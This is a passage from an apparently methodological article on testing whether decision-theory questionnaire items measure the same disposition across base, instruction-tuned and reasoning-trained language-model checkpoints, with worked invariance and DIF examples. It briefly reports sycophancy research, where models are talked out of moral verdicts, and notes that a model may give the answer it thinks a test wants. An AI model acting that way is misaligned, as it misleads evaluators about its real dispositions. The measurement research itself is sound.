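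With 20 models and 54 degrees of freedom, fit statistics are unreliable. Combining the twelve items into four averages of three leaves only two degrees of freedom and makes estimation easier. Plisiecki and colleagues combined items this way in their study of 206 open-weight models. However, averaging can hide an item that works differently from the others in its group.

If one factor fits at every stage, the last step is to fit all the stages together in one model, with the same items loading on the same factor but separate loadings and thresholds for each stage. This model is the baseline to which later tests add equality constraints. Its misfit is the sum of the misfit from each stage, so without the separate fits, a researcher can miss a poor fit in the base group when the other two groups fit well.

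Sometimes the procedure fails before that step. Peereboom and colleagues tried to fit the six factors of a standard personality inventory to two GPT models. For GPT-3.5, some estimated correlations between factors were above 1, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 the estimation did not converge. They therefore could not run the multi-group test against their human sample, where the fit was itself mediocre (CFI of 0.75). Because they treated repeated samples from one model as a population, their result is evidence about variation within a model. Differences between models might have a clearer factor structure.

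### Letter preferences and agreement

In a base group, the strongest factor could be a preference for an option letter. Let δⱼ be checkpoint j's preference for A, and let zᵢ be 1 if the EDT answer to item i is labelled A and −1 if it is labelled B. If the preference is unrelated to θ, the covariance between the log-odds of the EDT answer on two items is

Cov = zᵢzₖ Var(δ) + aᵢaₖ Var(θ)

Suppose the letter preference δ has variance 1, the disposition θ has variance 0.25, and both items have a = 1. The covariance between the items is then 1.25 if the EDT answer has the same letter in both and −0.75 if it has different letters. With six items where the EDT answer is A and six where it is B, a factor analysis would produce a letter factor four times as strong as the disposition, with positive loadings on the first six items and negative loadings on the other six. Swapping the options would reverse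 the sign of every loading. Averaging the log-odds over both option orders removes this factor.

A readiness to agree causes a similar problem in personality questionnaires. Their reverse-scored items, such as "I am introverted" on an extraversion scale, should load with the opposite sign from the others. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each complete a 60-item inventory 100 times per condition, usually with a different persona each time. None of the models reproduced the human pattern, in which each item loads mainly on one of five factors, and only GPT-4 showed some of the expected difference in sign. Without personas or a fixed first answer, the answers varied too little for factor analysis.

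These are old models, and the variation came mostly from personas rather than training, but later work has found related problems. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that factors in model answers often follow the direction in which items are scored instead of the intended traits. It treats a collapsed factor structure as a strong sign that configural invariance may fail, but not as a formal test.

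*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) formally compared people with models that imitated them using information about each person. When that information was demographic, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b matched the human grouping of personality items. DeepSeek V4-Flash matched it after one openness item was removed. The items removed for Qwen 3.5 Plus included four reverse-scored agreeableness items. When the information came from experiments on reasoning biases, Qwen failed the configural test outright. The result can therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, and a few items may cause most of the misfit. In a decision-theory study, it would be prudent to repeat the factor analysis with several task instructions.

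### Structure that appears after pretraining

Some evidence suggests that post-training changes how answers are organised. Plisiecki and colleagues found that two factors described the answers of all the scored models better than one (a χ² difference of 38.5 on one degree of freedom), although the fit was borderline (CFI = 0.90). The distress and warmth scales were fused in base checkpoints and separated only after post-training. If decision-theory items behaved the same way, a single EDT–CDT factor might fit the base models only because their answers do not yet show distinctions that appear in later models.

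Response habits could explain part of the fusion. Across all models, the two scales correlated at 0.36, but the correlation fell to 0.03 after the researchers adjusted for readiness to agree, which they measured with only four items. The base models' answers were also noisier and came from a different prompt format.

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, avoided the difference in format by giving the same plain text to seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They studied 16 psychological characteristics, such as loneliness and empathic concern. For each one, they compared a model's internal states when the prompt described a person with high scores and when it described a person with low scores, and used the difference as the direction for that characteristic. They then tested whether characteristics that were correlated among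 272 Taiwanese students also had similar directions in the model.

The correlations from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 14B matched the human ones at 0.66, where 1 is a perfect correlation, compared with 0.13 for its base version. No base model exceeded 0.14, but the small instruction-tuned models also scored near zero. When Hsu and colleagues trained linear predictors on the models' internal states, the resulting correlations matched the human ones at 0.82 in both base models they tested, and at 0.83 and 0.84 in the instruction-tuned versions. Post-training may therefore affect how a model organises or uses the information more than whether it has it.

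Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, provide the most detailed evidence about individual questions. They measured how easily 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages could be talked out of a verdict on a moral question. In Olmo 3 7B, this tendency rose sharply in the later part of base training, when instruction data first appeared. But knowing which questions a pretraining checkpoint gave way on most did little to predict which ones the finished model would. The checkpoint's pattern across questions removed at most 15% of the prediction error that remained after accounting for answers given without pressure. After SFT the figure was 53% for the Instruct model and 89% for the Think model, and after DPO it was above 90% for both.

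Models with a common base also differed. For Tülu 3 8B, its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while a model post-trained differently from the same base removed 19%. A factor structure depends on differences between models, so a pattern across questions within one model is not a factor structure. Still, if post-training rearranges the answers to decision-theory items this much, the correlations between items will probably change too. Similar average scores at two stages would not be evidence against such a rearrangement, since Huang and Cai often found different patterns behind similar averages.

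Many base models may give too few usable answers to test configural invariance. *STONIC* (2026) compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on questions about values. The share of usable answers was higher for the tuned version in every pair, by a median of 35 percentage points. On two of the paper's main measures, no base model gave enough usable answers for a comparison. Restricting the output to the option letters would fill in the missing answers, but preferences for particular letters would then affect the results more.

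### One factor may be the wrong factor

A single strong factor at every stage would meet the statistical requirement, but it wouldn't show that the factor is a leaning towards EDT. In their study of 45 questionnaires, Plisiecki and colleagues found one dimension that accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores between models. It correlated above 0.5 with 32 of the 45 scores, on subjects from empathy to emotional control. Models at one end were more likely to claim inner experiences, while those at the other gave more socially desirable answers. This dimension was better described as two tendencies, and most of the same team later split it, with new items, into the distress and warmth scales.

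*Plausible but Not Valid* also found that, on all four of its questionnaires, a general factor explained 8 to 12 percentage points more of the items' shared variation in model answers than in human answers. Model answers may therefore look one-dimensional even when a questionnaire measures several traits.

In decision-theory questionnaires, deference to experts is a plausible rival to an EDT–CDT factor. Deference would favour CDT answers to recognisable versions of Newcomb's problem, since *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists preferred two boxes. It could also produce more EDT answers to the item that cites the LessWrong survey, and have little effect on the clinic item, which cites nobody. The loadings on deference would then be negative, positive and near zero respectively, unlike those of an EDT–CDT factor. If instruction tuning creates differences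 in deference that base models lack, a second factor would appear.

To detect this factor, researchers need several items in matched versions, with and without a cited opinion. A single item is not enough, because the factor model cannot separate a factor that affects only one item from that item's leftover part u. At least three items per factor is a sensible minimum.

The items could also split into separate factors by type of question. Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements about a model's habits and with short scenarios that had four options. The two types ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Abstract questions about evidence and causation might likewise form one factor and questions about boxes and copies another. A total score would then combine what a checkpoint says about reasons for acting with what it says it would do.

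### Updatelessness as a second dimension

In reasoning-trained models, the most likely second factor may be the difference between EDT and FDT. Anthropic analysed 102 Claude Mythos 5 transcripts. The model gave FDT's answer in all 90 cases where it found that FDT and EDT agreed, and in 10 of the 12 where it found that they disagreed.

If EDT explained every choice, the model would have given the EDT answer all 102 times. It did so 90 to 92 times, an EDT score of about 90%. FDT accounts for 100 of the 102 answers. Nearly all the evidence for preferring FDT comes from the 12 cases where the two theories disagree. If the model had chosen at random in those cases, and the transcripts were independent, it would have had only a 2% chance of following FDT 10 or more times.

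Anthropic suggests that a trend towards FDT may describe the model better than one towards EDT. The evidence is limited because the model itself judged what FDT recommends, and no expert had labelled the answers. Transcripts that mention FDT may also be unrepresentative, and the model may have been giving the answer it thought the test wanted. However, Anthropic's suggestion is supported by the Kimi experimenters' direct questions about which decision theory is correct, to which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered FDT in all 100 attempts.

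A one-dimensional score hides the difference because so few items separate the two theories. Suppose a twelve-item short form includes one item like the letter about the scandal. A perfect follower of EDT scores 100%, and a perfect follower of FDT scores 92%, the same as a follower of EDT who misreads one question. FDT's answer to the letter therefore counts as a small step towards CDT, although FDT and CDT reach it by different reasoning.

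Much of the disagreement between FDT and EDT comes from updatelessness. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before it learned its present situation, and follows that policy even if what it has since learned makes another act look better. A constructed item shows the difference:

> Yesterday a forecaster tossed a fair coin. If it had landed heads, she would have sent you $900, but only if she had predicted that you would pay her $100 after tails. Her predictions are almost perfect. The coin landed tails, and she is asking for the $100. Do you pay?

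Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth about ½ × 900 − ½ × 100 = $400, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After tails, paying loses $100. Ordinary EDT and CDT both evaluate the options given that the coin landed tails, so both recommend refusing. FDT recommends paying. In Parfit's hitchhiker, another well-known case, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she can tell that the traveller will pay her once they reach town.

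| Case | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Letter about the scandal | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Coin toss, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in town | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

DTBench has a few questions of these kinds, but its scoring cannot make much use of the last two. Refusing counts as agreeing with both theories, and paying counts as agreeing with neither, which is also how a nonsensical answer is scored. The developers tentatively plan to measure updatelessness as a separate dimension, mainly by adding questions. They do not expect to add a dimension for FDT itself, because it is hard to construct cases where everyone would agree that FDT and an updateless version of EDT differ.

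In the two-factor model, η would be updatelessness. The coin and hitchhiker items should load on η alone. The letter item, scored towards EDT, should load positively on θ and negatively on η. Newcomb's problem should load positively on both, because an agent that commits before the prediction has a reason to take one box even under CDT. If most of the questionnaire's items involve predictors, a rise in the total score could therefore come from either disposition. A short form with three coin-toss or hitchhiker items, three letter items and six items about predictors and copies might allow the factor analysis to separate the two.

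The factors would separate clearly only if the checkpoints could also follow the reasoning. A base model answering from next-token probabilities may treat the coin item as an ordinary request for money, and its answer would then reflect generosity or caution. Updatelessness might therefore appear as a factor only in the reasoning-trained group.

### Comparisons without configural invariance

If configural invariance fails, a difference in total scores between the stages has no single meaning, but researchers can still compare individual items. For example, they can report that reasoning-trained checkpoints lend the nurse in 70% of answers and instruction-tuned ones in 50%, provided that both used the same response mode. Attributing that difference to a leaning towards EDT would take further evidence.

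The failure may also involve only one stage. If the instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models share a structure that the base models lack, the researcher can continue testing those two stages and describe the base models separately. The predictor items might also form one factor at all three stages even if the abstract questions do not, but a score based on those items would support claims only about predictors. Choosing items because they fit and then testing them on the same checkpoints would exaggerate their consistency, so the researcher should choose them using some model families and test them on others.

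The change in structure can itself be a result. If updatelessness separates from the EDT–CDT factor only in reasoning-trained models, and does so across several model families and task instructions, then reasoning training has changed which decision problems a model answers alike. This change might not show up in the average EDT score, which could stay at 50% throughout.

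## Metric and scalar invariance: whether loadings and thresholds stay equal

Even if one EDT–CDT factor underlies the same items at every stage, the same disposition may produce different answers at different stages. The formula from the anxiety example, known as the item response function, shows what has to stay equal:

P(EDT answer | θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Near θ = b, raising θ by 0.1 raises the EDT rate by about 2.5a percentage points, or 3.75 points for an item with a = 1.5.

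The conversion from the factor model's loading λ and cut-off τ takes a more general form when the residual ε can have any standard deviation σ:

a ≈ 1.7λ/σ and b = τ/λ

D'Urso, De Roover and colleagues (2021), in *Scale length does matter*, explain that the factor-analysis and item-response approaches differ mainly in habit. Factor analysts usually test all the items at once, while users of item response models test them one by one. Here, the test of all the items comes first because it shows whether any loadings or thresholds differ across training stages.

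### What each constraint permits

The researcher fits a series of nested models, each of which adds constraints to the one before. For ten items and two stages, with EDT rates as the data, the series looks like this:

| Model | Equal at both stages | Free a's, b's, and means and variances of θ | What the researcher can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to the factor | 40 | The pattern of items |
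| Metric | Also every a | 31 | The spread of θ and its relations with other variables |
| Scalar | Also every b | 22 | Average θ |

The metric model estimates ten loadings instead of twenty but adds the variance of θ at the second stage, so it has nine fewer parameters than the configural model. The scalar model has nine fewer than the metric model, because it estimates ten thresholds instead of twenty and adds the difference in mean θ between the stages.

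Suppose an item has b = 0 and its loading rises from 1 to 2. A checkpoint at θ = 1 then gives the EDT answer 88% of the time instead of 73%, and one at θ = −1 gives it 12% of the time instead of 27%. The item now exaggerates the differences between checkpoints. If models that understand decision theory better also lean further towards EDT, that relation will look steeper on this item after training, even if it hasn't changed. Researchers usually test loadings first because a change in loading can, as here, make the EDT answer more likely at one checkpoint and less likely at another, which no single change in threshold can describe.

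Researchers sometimes have to stop at the metric level. *Inequality in socio-emotional skills* (Attanasio, Blundell and colleagues, 2020) compared British children born in 1970 with children born around 2000, using eleven questions that mothers answered when the children were about five. The loadings were similar enough in the two cohorts, but the levels of the answers were not. The researchers could therefore tell that inequality in these skills had grown, but not whether the average child had more or less of them. A decision-theory study might likewise show that reasoning-trained models differ more among themselves than instruction-tuned ones do, but not which group leans further towards EDT.

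### Ten items and an unchanged disposition

In a constructed example, a checkpoint has θ = 0 both before and after instruction tuning. Seven of ten items stay as they were. The other three, each with a = 1.5, move from b = 0.5 to b = −0.5, perhaps because they involve helping another party and the tuned model treats helping as part of its job. The EDT rate on each of the three is:

- before tuning, 1 / (1 + e^0.75) = 32.1%
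- after tuning, 1 / (1 + e^−0.75) = 67.9%

Each of the three items rises by 35.8 points, so the ten-item average rises by 3 × 35.8 / 10, or about 10.7 points, with no change in disposition.

If the seven stable items have a = 1.5 and b = 0, the score rises from 44.6% to 55.4%, and a researcher who assumed invariance would infer that the disposition θ had risen by about 0.3. But a real rise of 0.3 would have affected all ten items, moving the seven from 50% to 61% and the other three from 32% to 43%. Instead, the seven stayed at 50%. The scalar model can fit only changes that a shift in θ would produce, so it fits these answers badly, and the researcher learns from the poor fit that the total is misleading.

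### Changes that no invariance test can detect

Adding 1 to a stage's θ and 1 to every b leaves every probability the same, because

a[(θ + 1) − (b + 1)] = a(θ − b)

If training moves all ten thresholds by the same amount, the scalar model therefore fits perfectly and attributes the whole movement to θ. This could easily happen. For example, if the EDT answer to every item also sounds cooperative, and instruction tuning makes models favour cooperative-sounding answers, all the thresholds would fall together. Adding more samples, models or items of the same kind would not reveal the threshold shift. Including items whose EDT answer sounds selfish would help, because the same preference would raise their thresholds while lowering the others.

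The same arithmetic applies to the ten-item example. The researcher has to hold something constant in order to put the two stages on one scale, and the estimated change in disposition depends on what that is:

| Held constant | Change in θ | Change in b, three items | Change in b, seven items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven items | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The three items | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| The average of all ten thresholds | +0.3 | −0.7 | +0.3 |

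All three rows imply exactly the same answers, and the first is true in the example only by stipulation. With real checkpoints, the researcher needs a reason to believe that particular items stayed the same, which is the problem of choosing anchor items. Holding the average constant across training stages assumes that the changes in the thresholds cancel out. Here they don't, so the rule produces a rise in θ that never happened. Braeken and van Laar's *Assessing the Measurement Equivalence of a set of Items* recommends a rule of this type for comparing the items within one test, because it puts the latent variable on the scale of the average item.

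The unit of θ is also arbitrary, because doubling θ and every b while halving every a leaves the probabilities unchanged. A test of metric invariance can therefore detect only changes in the loadings relative to one another.

### Why two-option answers are harder to test

With a single EDT or CDT answer from each checkpoint to each item, another difficulty arises. If Φ stands for the cumulative normal curve, and ν is an intercept that researchers usually set to zero, the factor model for an item is

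P(EDT answer | θ) = Φ((ν + λθ − τ) / σ)

This has four item parameters, but the answers can determine only two quantities, the slope λ/σ and the constant (ν − τ)/σ. Suppose the estimates for one item are λ = 0.8, τ = 0.4 and σ = 0.6 at the base stage, and λ = 0.6, τ = 0 and σ = 0.8 after instruction tuning, with ν = 0 at both. The loadings and thresholds look different. Now divide everything by λ and move the threshold into the intercept:

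| Stage | λ | τ | ν | σ | Expression inside Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1.33θ − 0.67 |
| Instruction-tuned | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.75θ |

The loadings and thresholds are now equal, and the probabilities have not changed. The researcher can equate them this way for every item with a positive loading. A model with equal loadings and thresholds therefore fits two-option data exactly as well as the configural model, unless the researcher also restricts the intercepts or the σ's.

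Wu and Estabrook (2016), in *Identification of Confirmatory Factor Analysis Models of Different Levels of Invariance*, worked out which constraints researchers can test for items with different numbers of options. They warn that a condition that only sets the scale in the configural model can restrict the model once researchers add an equality constraint, and that different choices of condition can then lead to different conclusions. Attanasio and colleagues, who used this approach, say researchers cannot test equal loadings alone against the configural model, or equal thresholds alone when items have three options or fewer.

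Software defaults can hide this problem. In *measEq.syntax (Wu&Estabrook) for binary items*, a question posted to a forum for users of the factor-analysis program lavaan, Perez (2025) simulated two groups with equal loadings and thresholds on twenty two-option items. Constraining both to be equal across groups should not have affected the fit, but the χ² statistic, which measures misfit, rose from 219 to 255. Victoria Savalei replied that the program's default restrictions on the intercepts and residual variances had made these constraints testable. The rise of 36 was therefore evidence about all the restrictions together, not about loadings and thresholds alone.

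Testing a and b together is enough for most questions about checkpoints. Measurement invariance requires equal answer probabilities at a given θ, and these depend only on a and b. If a differs, invariance has failed, whether the cause is a weaker link with the disposition or more noise. In *Longitudinal Measurement Invariance with Binary Data*, Starlinger (2026) asked the same forum about five yes-or-no measures of ADHD symptoms taken on four occasions. Terrence Jorgensen, a methodologist at the University of Amsterdam, similarly recommended skipping the metric step and comparing the scalar model directly with the configural one.

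Jorgensen would leave the residual variances free in the scalar model where possible. This requires less than equal a's, and it may not be enough for comparing averages. If λθ − τ = 1 for an item, the checkpoint gives the EDT answer 84% of the time when σ = 1 but 69% of the time when σ = 2, even though θ, λ and τ are the same. More noise moves rates towards 50%. If base models answer more noisily than their post-trained versions and most items have EDT rates above 50%, the base models will score lower on EDT because of the noise alone.

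Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, simulated this situation with ten items and two groups that had the same average on the latent variable. When the residual variance of three items was 2.25 times as large in one group, comparing average scores on two-option items gave a false positive in up to 18% of data sets instead of the intended 5%. They conclude that comparing averages on two-option items requires strict invariance, which adds equal residual variances to equal loadings and thresholds. In one simulated data set of 1,000 respondents, the true difference in the latent averages was 0.2. The estimated range for this difference was −0.54 to 1.12 when the residual variances were left free, and 0.04 to 0.76 when those that were truly equal were set equal in the model.

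Items with more answer options suffer less from these problems. According to Tse and colleagues, scalar invariance is enough for comparing latent averages when items have three or more ordered options, although comparing raw scores still requires strict invariance. A decision-theory questionnaire could ask how strongly the respondent prefers one act to the other on a five-point scale. Starlinger's team merged answer options because some answers were so unevenly distributed, but the researcher should avoid doing this, since merging five points into two reduces the thresholds per item from four to one.

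### Many samples per item

Language models offer a way out that human surveys rarely have, because repeated sampling turns each answer into an EDT rate. For item i, checkpoint j and stage s, the one-factor formula for the log-odds of that rate is

log-oddsᵢⱼₛ = aᵢₛ(θⱼₛ − bᵢₛ) + uᵢⱼₛ

The left-hand side is now a number on a known scale rather than an unobserved leaning. The researcher can estimate the variance of the leftover part u instead of assuming it, and can test the loadings and thresholds in separate steps, as with any numerical scale. Drawing many samples therefore helps with the two-option problem, but it doesn't add respondents and can't reveal a shift common to all items.

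The rates need to be reasonably precise. The standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(np(1 − p)) for n samples and a true rate p. At a rate of 50%, the standard error is 0.45 with 20 samples and 0.06 with 1,000. At 95%, it is 1.0 with 20 samples and 0.15 with 1,000. If one stage has more extreme rates than another, its log-odds will be noisier, and a researcher who ignores this could mistake sampling error for a real difference in u.

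When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, the log-odds are infinite. A common fix is to add half an answer to each count. A checkpoint that gives the EDT answer 20 times out of 20 then gets log-odds of ln(20.5/0.5) = 3.7, and one that gives it 1,000 times out of 1,000 gets 7.6. Two equally unanimous checkpoints can therefore differ by almost four units just because one was sampled more. A better approach is to model the counts as binomial and use the formula above for the underlying log-odds. Then 20 out of 20 implies only that the rate is probably above 86%, and 1,000 out of 1,000 that it is probably above 99.7%.

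That still provides little information if unanimous answers are common. When every checkpoint at a stage answers an item with a rate of 0 or 1, a thousand samples from a checkpoint contain no more information than one answer, and the two-option problem returns. This is a realistic concern for post-trained models, since both twin prisoner's dilemma questions that the Kimi experimenters asked 20 times started at 0 out of 20. Next-token probabilities are never exactly 0 or 1, but very small ones may reflect how the model handles answer letters more than how strongly it favors an option.

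The scale used for the responses can also affect whether loadings appear equal. *Problematic smartphone use is more strongly associated with academic procrastination* describes a questionnaire given to students at two educational stages. When the researchers treated the ratings as continuous numbers, equal loadings were acceptable (p = 0.065). When they treated the ratings as ordered categories and used a somewhat different factor model, the data clearly contradicted equal loadings, and they did not compare the latent means. A study based on EDT rates should therefore check that its conclusions hold with both the binomial model and the simpler log-odds.

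Log-odds also make it easier to see a change that is particularly likely in language models. Suppose post-training doubles a checkpoint's log-odds on every item, making it more decisive without changing which answers it is more likely to give. For a checkpoint at θ = 0, the EDT rate rises from 62% to 73% on an item with a = 1 and b = −0.5, and falls from 38% to 27% on an item with a = 1 and b = 0.5. The average stays the same on a questionnaire with equal numbers of both items, but rises by 11 percentage points on one made up only of the first kind.

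Because the unit of θ is arbitrary, the metric model fits this change perfectly by keeping the loadings at 1 and doubling θ and the thresholds. The scalar model fits badly if the thresholds lie on both sides of zero, because they have moved in opposite directions, one from −0.5 to −1 and the other from 0.5 to 1. If all the thresholds started at −0.5, they moved by the same amount, so the scalar model fits and the greater decisiveness appears as a leaning towards EDT. A questionnaire for comparing training stages should therefore include some items on which most checkpoints give the CDT answer.

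### Deciding whether the fit has become worse

Constraints always make the fit at least slightly worse. The likelihood-ratio test compares the maximum log-likelihoods of the two models:

G² = 2(ln L_free − ln L_equal)

If the constraints are true and the sample is large, G² follows a χ² distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of parameters the constraints remove. With ten items and two stages, there are nine degrees of freedom for the loadings and nine for the thresholds, and a value above 16.9 is significant at the 5% level. With three stages, each step has 18 degrees of freedom and the critical value is 28.9.

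Whether such a test would detect the three altered items depends on how far their thresholds moved. With 20 unrelated models at each stage, precisely measured rates, loadings of 1.5 on all ten items, and a standard deviation of 1 for u, a change of 1 in three thresholds would give an average G² of about 56, far above 16.9. If the three thresholds moved by only 0.5, the average would be about 21, and the test would fail to detect the change roughly 35% of the time. Yet a move from 0.5 to 0 on three items still adds 5.4 points to the score, so a non-significant result with 20 models is compatible with a spurious shift of several points. The real power would probably be lower because models from the same family resemble one another.

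In large human samples, the difficulty is the reverse. Attanasio and colleagues had more than 15,000 children, and by the χ² test every level of invariance failed. Researchers therefore often look at how much a fit index changes. One such index is the CFI, and another is the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which measures misfit per degree of freedom. For G groups with N respondents in total, it is

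RMSEA = √(G · max(χ² − df, 0) / (df · N))

The usual cut-offs come from simulations by Cheung and Rensvold (2002) and Chen (2007). Many researchers reject invariance if the CFI falls by more than 0.01 or the RMSEA rises by more than 0.015, though D'Urso and colleagues give a cut-off of 0.01 for both.

These rules can be lenient. *The mediating role of psychological entitlement* surveyed students three times and accepted scalar invariance for a scale of prosocial behaviour because the CFI fell by only 0.003. In the same step, χ² rose by 51 for 10 additional degrees of freedom, when a rise of 18 would have been significant. Accepting invariance may be reasonable if the differences were too small to matter, but a small fall in the CFI does not show how far they would have moved the average score.

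With a few dozen models, noise is more likely to push fit indices past the cut-offs. A correct one-factor model of ten items in two groups has 70 degrees of freedom, so its χ² averages 70 with a standard deviation of about 12. With 2,000 respondents, a χ² one standard deviation above the average gives an RMSEA of 0.013. With 40 models, it gives 0.092. Differences of 0.01 or 0.015 therefore mean very little with 40 models, because a correct model produces values above 0.09 about one time in six. D'Urso and colleagues saw signs of this even with 250 people per group, where the RMSEA rule wrongly rejected equal loadings in more than 10% of their simulated data sets for five-item scales.

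Researchers developed other cut-offs for even larger samples. *A large-scale empirical investigation of measurement invariance decisions* (Baghaei, Strietholt and Christiansen, 2026) allowed the RMSEA to rise by up to 0.05 at the metric step, based on simulations with 10 or 20 groups of 600 to 6,000 people. It examined 33 questionnaire scales from an international study of computer skills in 32 education systems. Under the factor-analytic criteria, 19 scales failed at the configural step and only one reached scalar invariance, whereas all but one or two passed under a criterion from item response theory.

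That second criterion was the root mean square deviation (RMSD), the typical distance between a group's answer curve for an item and the curve fitted to all groups together. Baghaei and colleagues flagged an item only if its RMSD was above 0.25. This rule would pass all three altered items in the ten-item example. The joint curve would run about halfway between the curves for the two stages, and if θ has a standard normal distribution, each stage's curve would differ from it by an RMSD of about 0.14. The 10.8-point rise would then look like a change in disposition. The stricter cut-off of 0.12, which the PISA school tests used for cognitive scales in 2015, would flag all three items.

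Researchers should choose their criteria before seeing the results, because there are so many to choose from. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (2016), a review of published tests, found that studies that reported alternative fit indices tended to achieve higher levels of invariance. Researchers could easily have picked a convenient index, though this finding doesn't prove that any did.

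Researchers studying checkpoints can calculate their own cut-offs. They fit the scalar model, use it to simulate perhaps 1,000 data sets with the same items, lineages and numbers of samples, and refit both models to each. If 5% of the simulated values of G² exceed 24, they use 24 as the cut-off instead of the textbook 16.9. They can also simulate threshold changes large enough to move the score by five points and report how often the test detects them. The accuracy of the simulations depends on the fitted model, so they should include the dependence between related checkpoints.

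### Matched lineages and leftover answers

Treating the stages as separate groups assumes that they contain different respondents, which is not true of matched lineages. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* explains that researchers who measure the same people repeatedly usually put each person's answers from all occasions into one row and fit a single model with a separate factor for each occasion. A lineage can likewise be one row, with ten columns each for its base model, instruction-tuned version and reasoning-trained version.

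The item residuals, the u's, then need to correlate across stages. The covariance between item i at stage s and item k at stage t is

Cov = aᵢₛ aₖₜ Cov(θₛ, θₜ) + ψᵢₛₜ

where the last term, ψ, appears only when i and k are the same item. Suppose all loadings are 1.5 and the dispositions at the two stages have a covariance of 0.5. Answers to different items then have a covariance of 1.125 across stages. If lineages also carry over their peculiar reactions to individual questions, with ψ = 0.6, answers to the same item have a covariance of 1.725. A model without ψ cannot reproduce both figures, so it will fit badly even if every loading and threshold is equal, and the researcher may blame the items.

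Including these correlations also makes threshold comparisons more sensitive, just as matching makes comparisons of average scores more precise. If u has a variance of 1 at both stages and ψ is 0.6, the difference between a lineage's two residuals has a variance of 0.8, compared with 2 for unrelated models. With 20 lineages, the chance of detecting the half-unit change in three thresholds rises from 65% to about 99%. If the researcher treats the stages as unrelated groups, the test uses the larger variance and loses most of this advantage.

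Twenty lineages are too few to estimate everything freely. Thirty columns have 465 variances and covariances, and 20 rows cannot determine them all. A separate ψ for each item and each pair of stages adds 30 parameters to a model that is already too large. A simpler version splits each residual into two parts:

uᵢⱼₛ = mᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₛ

Here mᵢⱼ is lineage j's deviation on item i that persists across stages, and eᵢⱼₛ is the deviation specific to stage s. If m has the same variance for every item, one parameter replaces 30.

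This version assumes that the base model resembles each descendant as closely as the descendants resemble each other, which is doubtful for language models. Huang and Cai found that the pattern of answers in finished models mostly took shape during SFT, and the Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3 both started from the same round of SFT. Their residuals may therefore resemble each other more than they resemble the base model's. A second term shared only by the two later stages would allow for this, but it requires one more parameter.

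## Differential item functioning: finding the items that changed

If the scalar model fits badly, at least one item works differently at different training stages, but the misfit doesn't show which. Researchers look for such items with tests for differential item functioning (DIF), which compare answers to one item between groups matched on the disposition. Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in *Differential Item Functioning* that matching is essential because two groups with different dispositions will answer an item differently even if it works the same way in both.

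Suppose that, at both stages, checkpoints with low EDT scores on the rest of the questionnaire give the EDT answer to the envelope item 25% of the time, and checkpoints with high scores give it 60% of the time. If 60 of 80 instruction-tuned checkpoints score low and 60 of 80 reasoning-trained checkpoints score high, the overall EDT rates on the item are 34% and 51%. The item has no DIF, because checkpoints with similar scores give the EDT answer at the same rate at both stages.

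### Matching on the other answers

The simplest variable to match on is the rest score, the number of EDT answers a checkpoint gives to all the other items. In a twelve-item short form it runs from 0 to 11. The difference between two stages in the log-odds of an EDT answer, for checkpoints with disposition θ, is

Δ(θ) = δ + γθ

If only the threshold has moved, γ is zero and the difference is the same at every θ, which is called uniform DIF. If the loading has changed, γ is not zero and the difference depends on θ, which is called non-uniform DIF.

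Rest scores measure θ imperfectly because they come from few items. Suppose that 70% of the variation in rest scores within each stage reflects θ, and that the average θ is one standard deviation higher after reasoning training. If a checkpoint from before this training and one from after it have the same rest score, the later one's expected θ will still be 0.3 standard deviations higher, because the best estimate for each lies partway between its score and the average for its stage. On an item with a loading of 1.5, that difference raises the probability of the EDT answer by about 11 percentage points. Every unchanged item would therefore seem to have moved towards EDT.

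Including the studied item in the score solves this problem if all the loadings are equal and no item has DIF. In that case, as Wallin and Huang explain, the total score contains all the information the answers provide about θ. With unequal loadings it does not, and some of the bias can remain.

### The Mantel–Haenszel method

The Mantel–Haenszel method compares the stages within each score group and then combines the comparisons. In this constructed example, 80 checkpoints at each stage answer one item once:

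| Score on the other items | Stage | EDT answers | CDT answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Instruction-tuned | 10 | 30 |
| Low | Reasoning-trained | 20 | 20 |
| High | Instruction-tuned | 24 | 16 |
| High | Reasoning-trained | 32 | 8 |

In score group k, let A and B be the numbers of EDT and CDT answers from instruction-tuned checkpoints, C and D the same numbers from reasoning-trained ones, and N the total. The common odds ratio is

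α = Σₖ(AₖDₖ/Nₖ) / Σₖ(BₖCₖ/Nₖ)

The numerator is (10 × 20 + 24 × 8)/80 = 4.9 and the denominator is (30 × 20 + 16 × 32)/80 = 13.9, so α is about 0.35. An instruction-tuned checkpoint's odds of giving an EDT answer are about a third of those of a reasoning-trained checkpoint with a similar score.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American test developer, converts this ratio to a scale called delta:

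ETS delta = −2.35 ln α = +2.45

The positive sign means that reasoning-trained checkpoints are more likely to give the EDT answer to this item than matched instruction-tuned ones. By the ETS convention, values below 1 are negligible, and values of at least 1.5 are large if they are also significantly greater than 1. If instruction-tuned checkpoints gave the EDT answer to this item half the time, matched reasoning-trained ones would give it 74% of the time. On a twelve-item questionnaire, that difference would raise the average score by about two percentage points.

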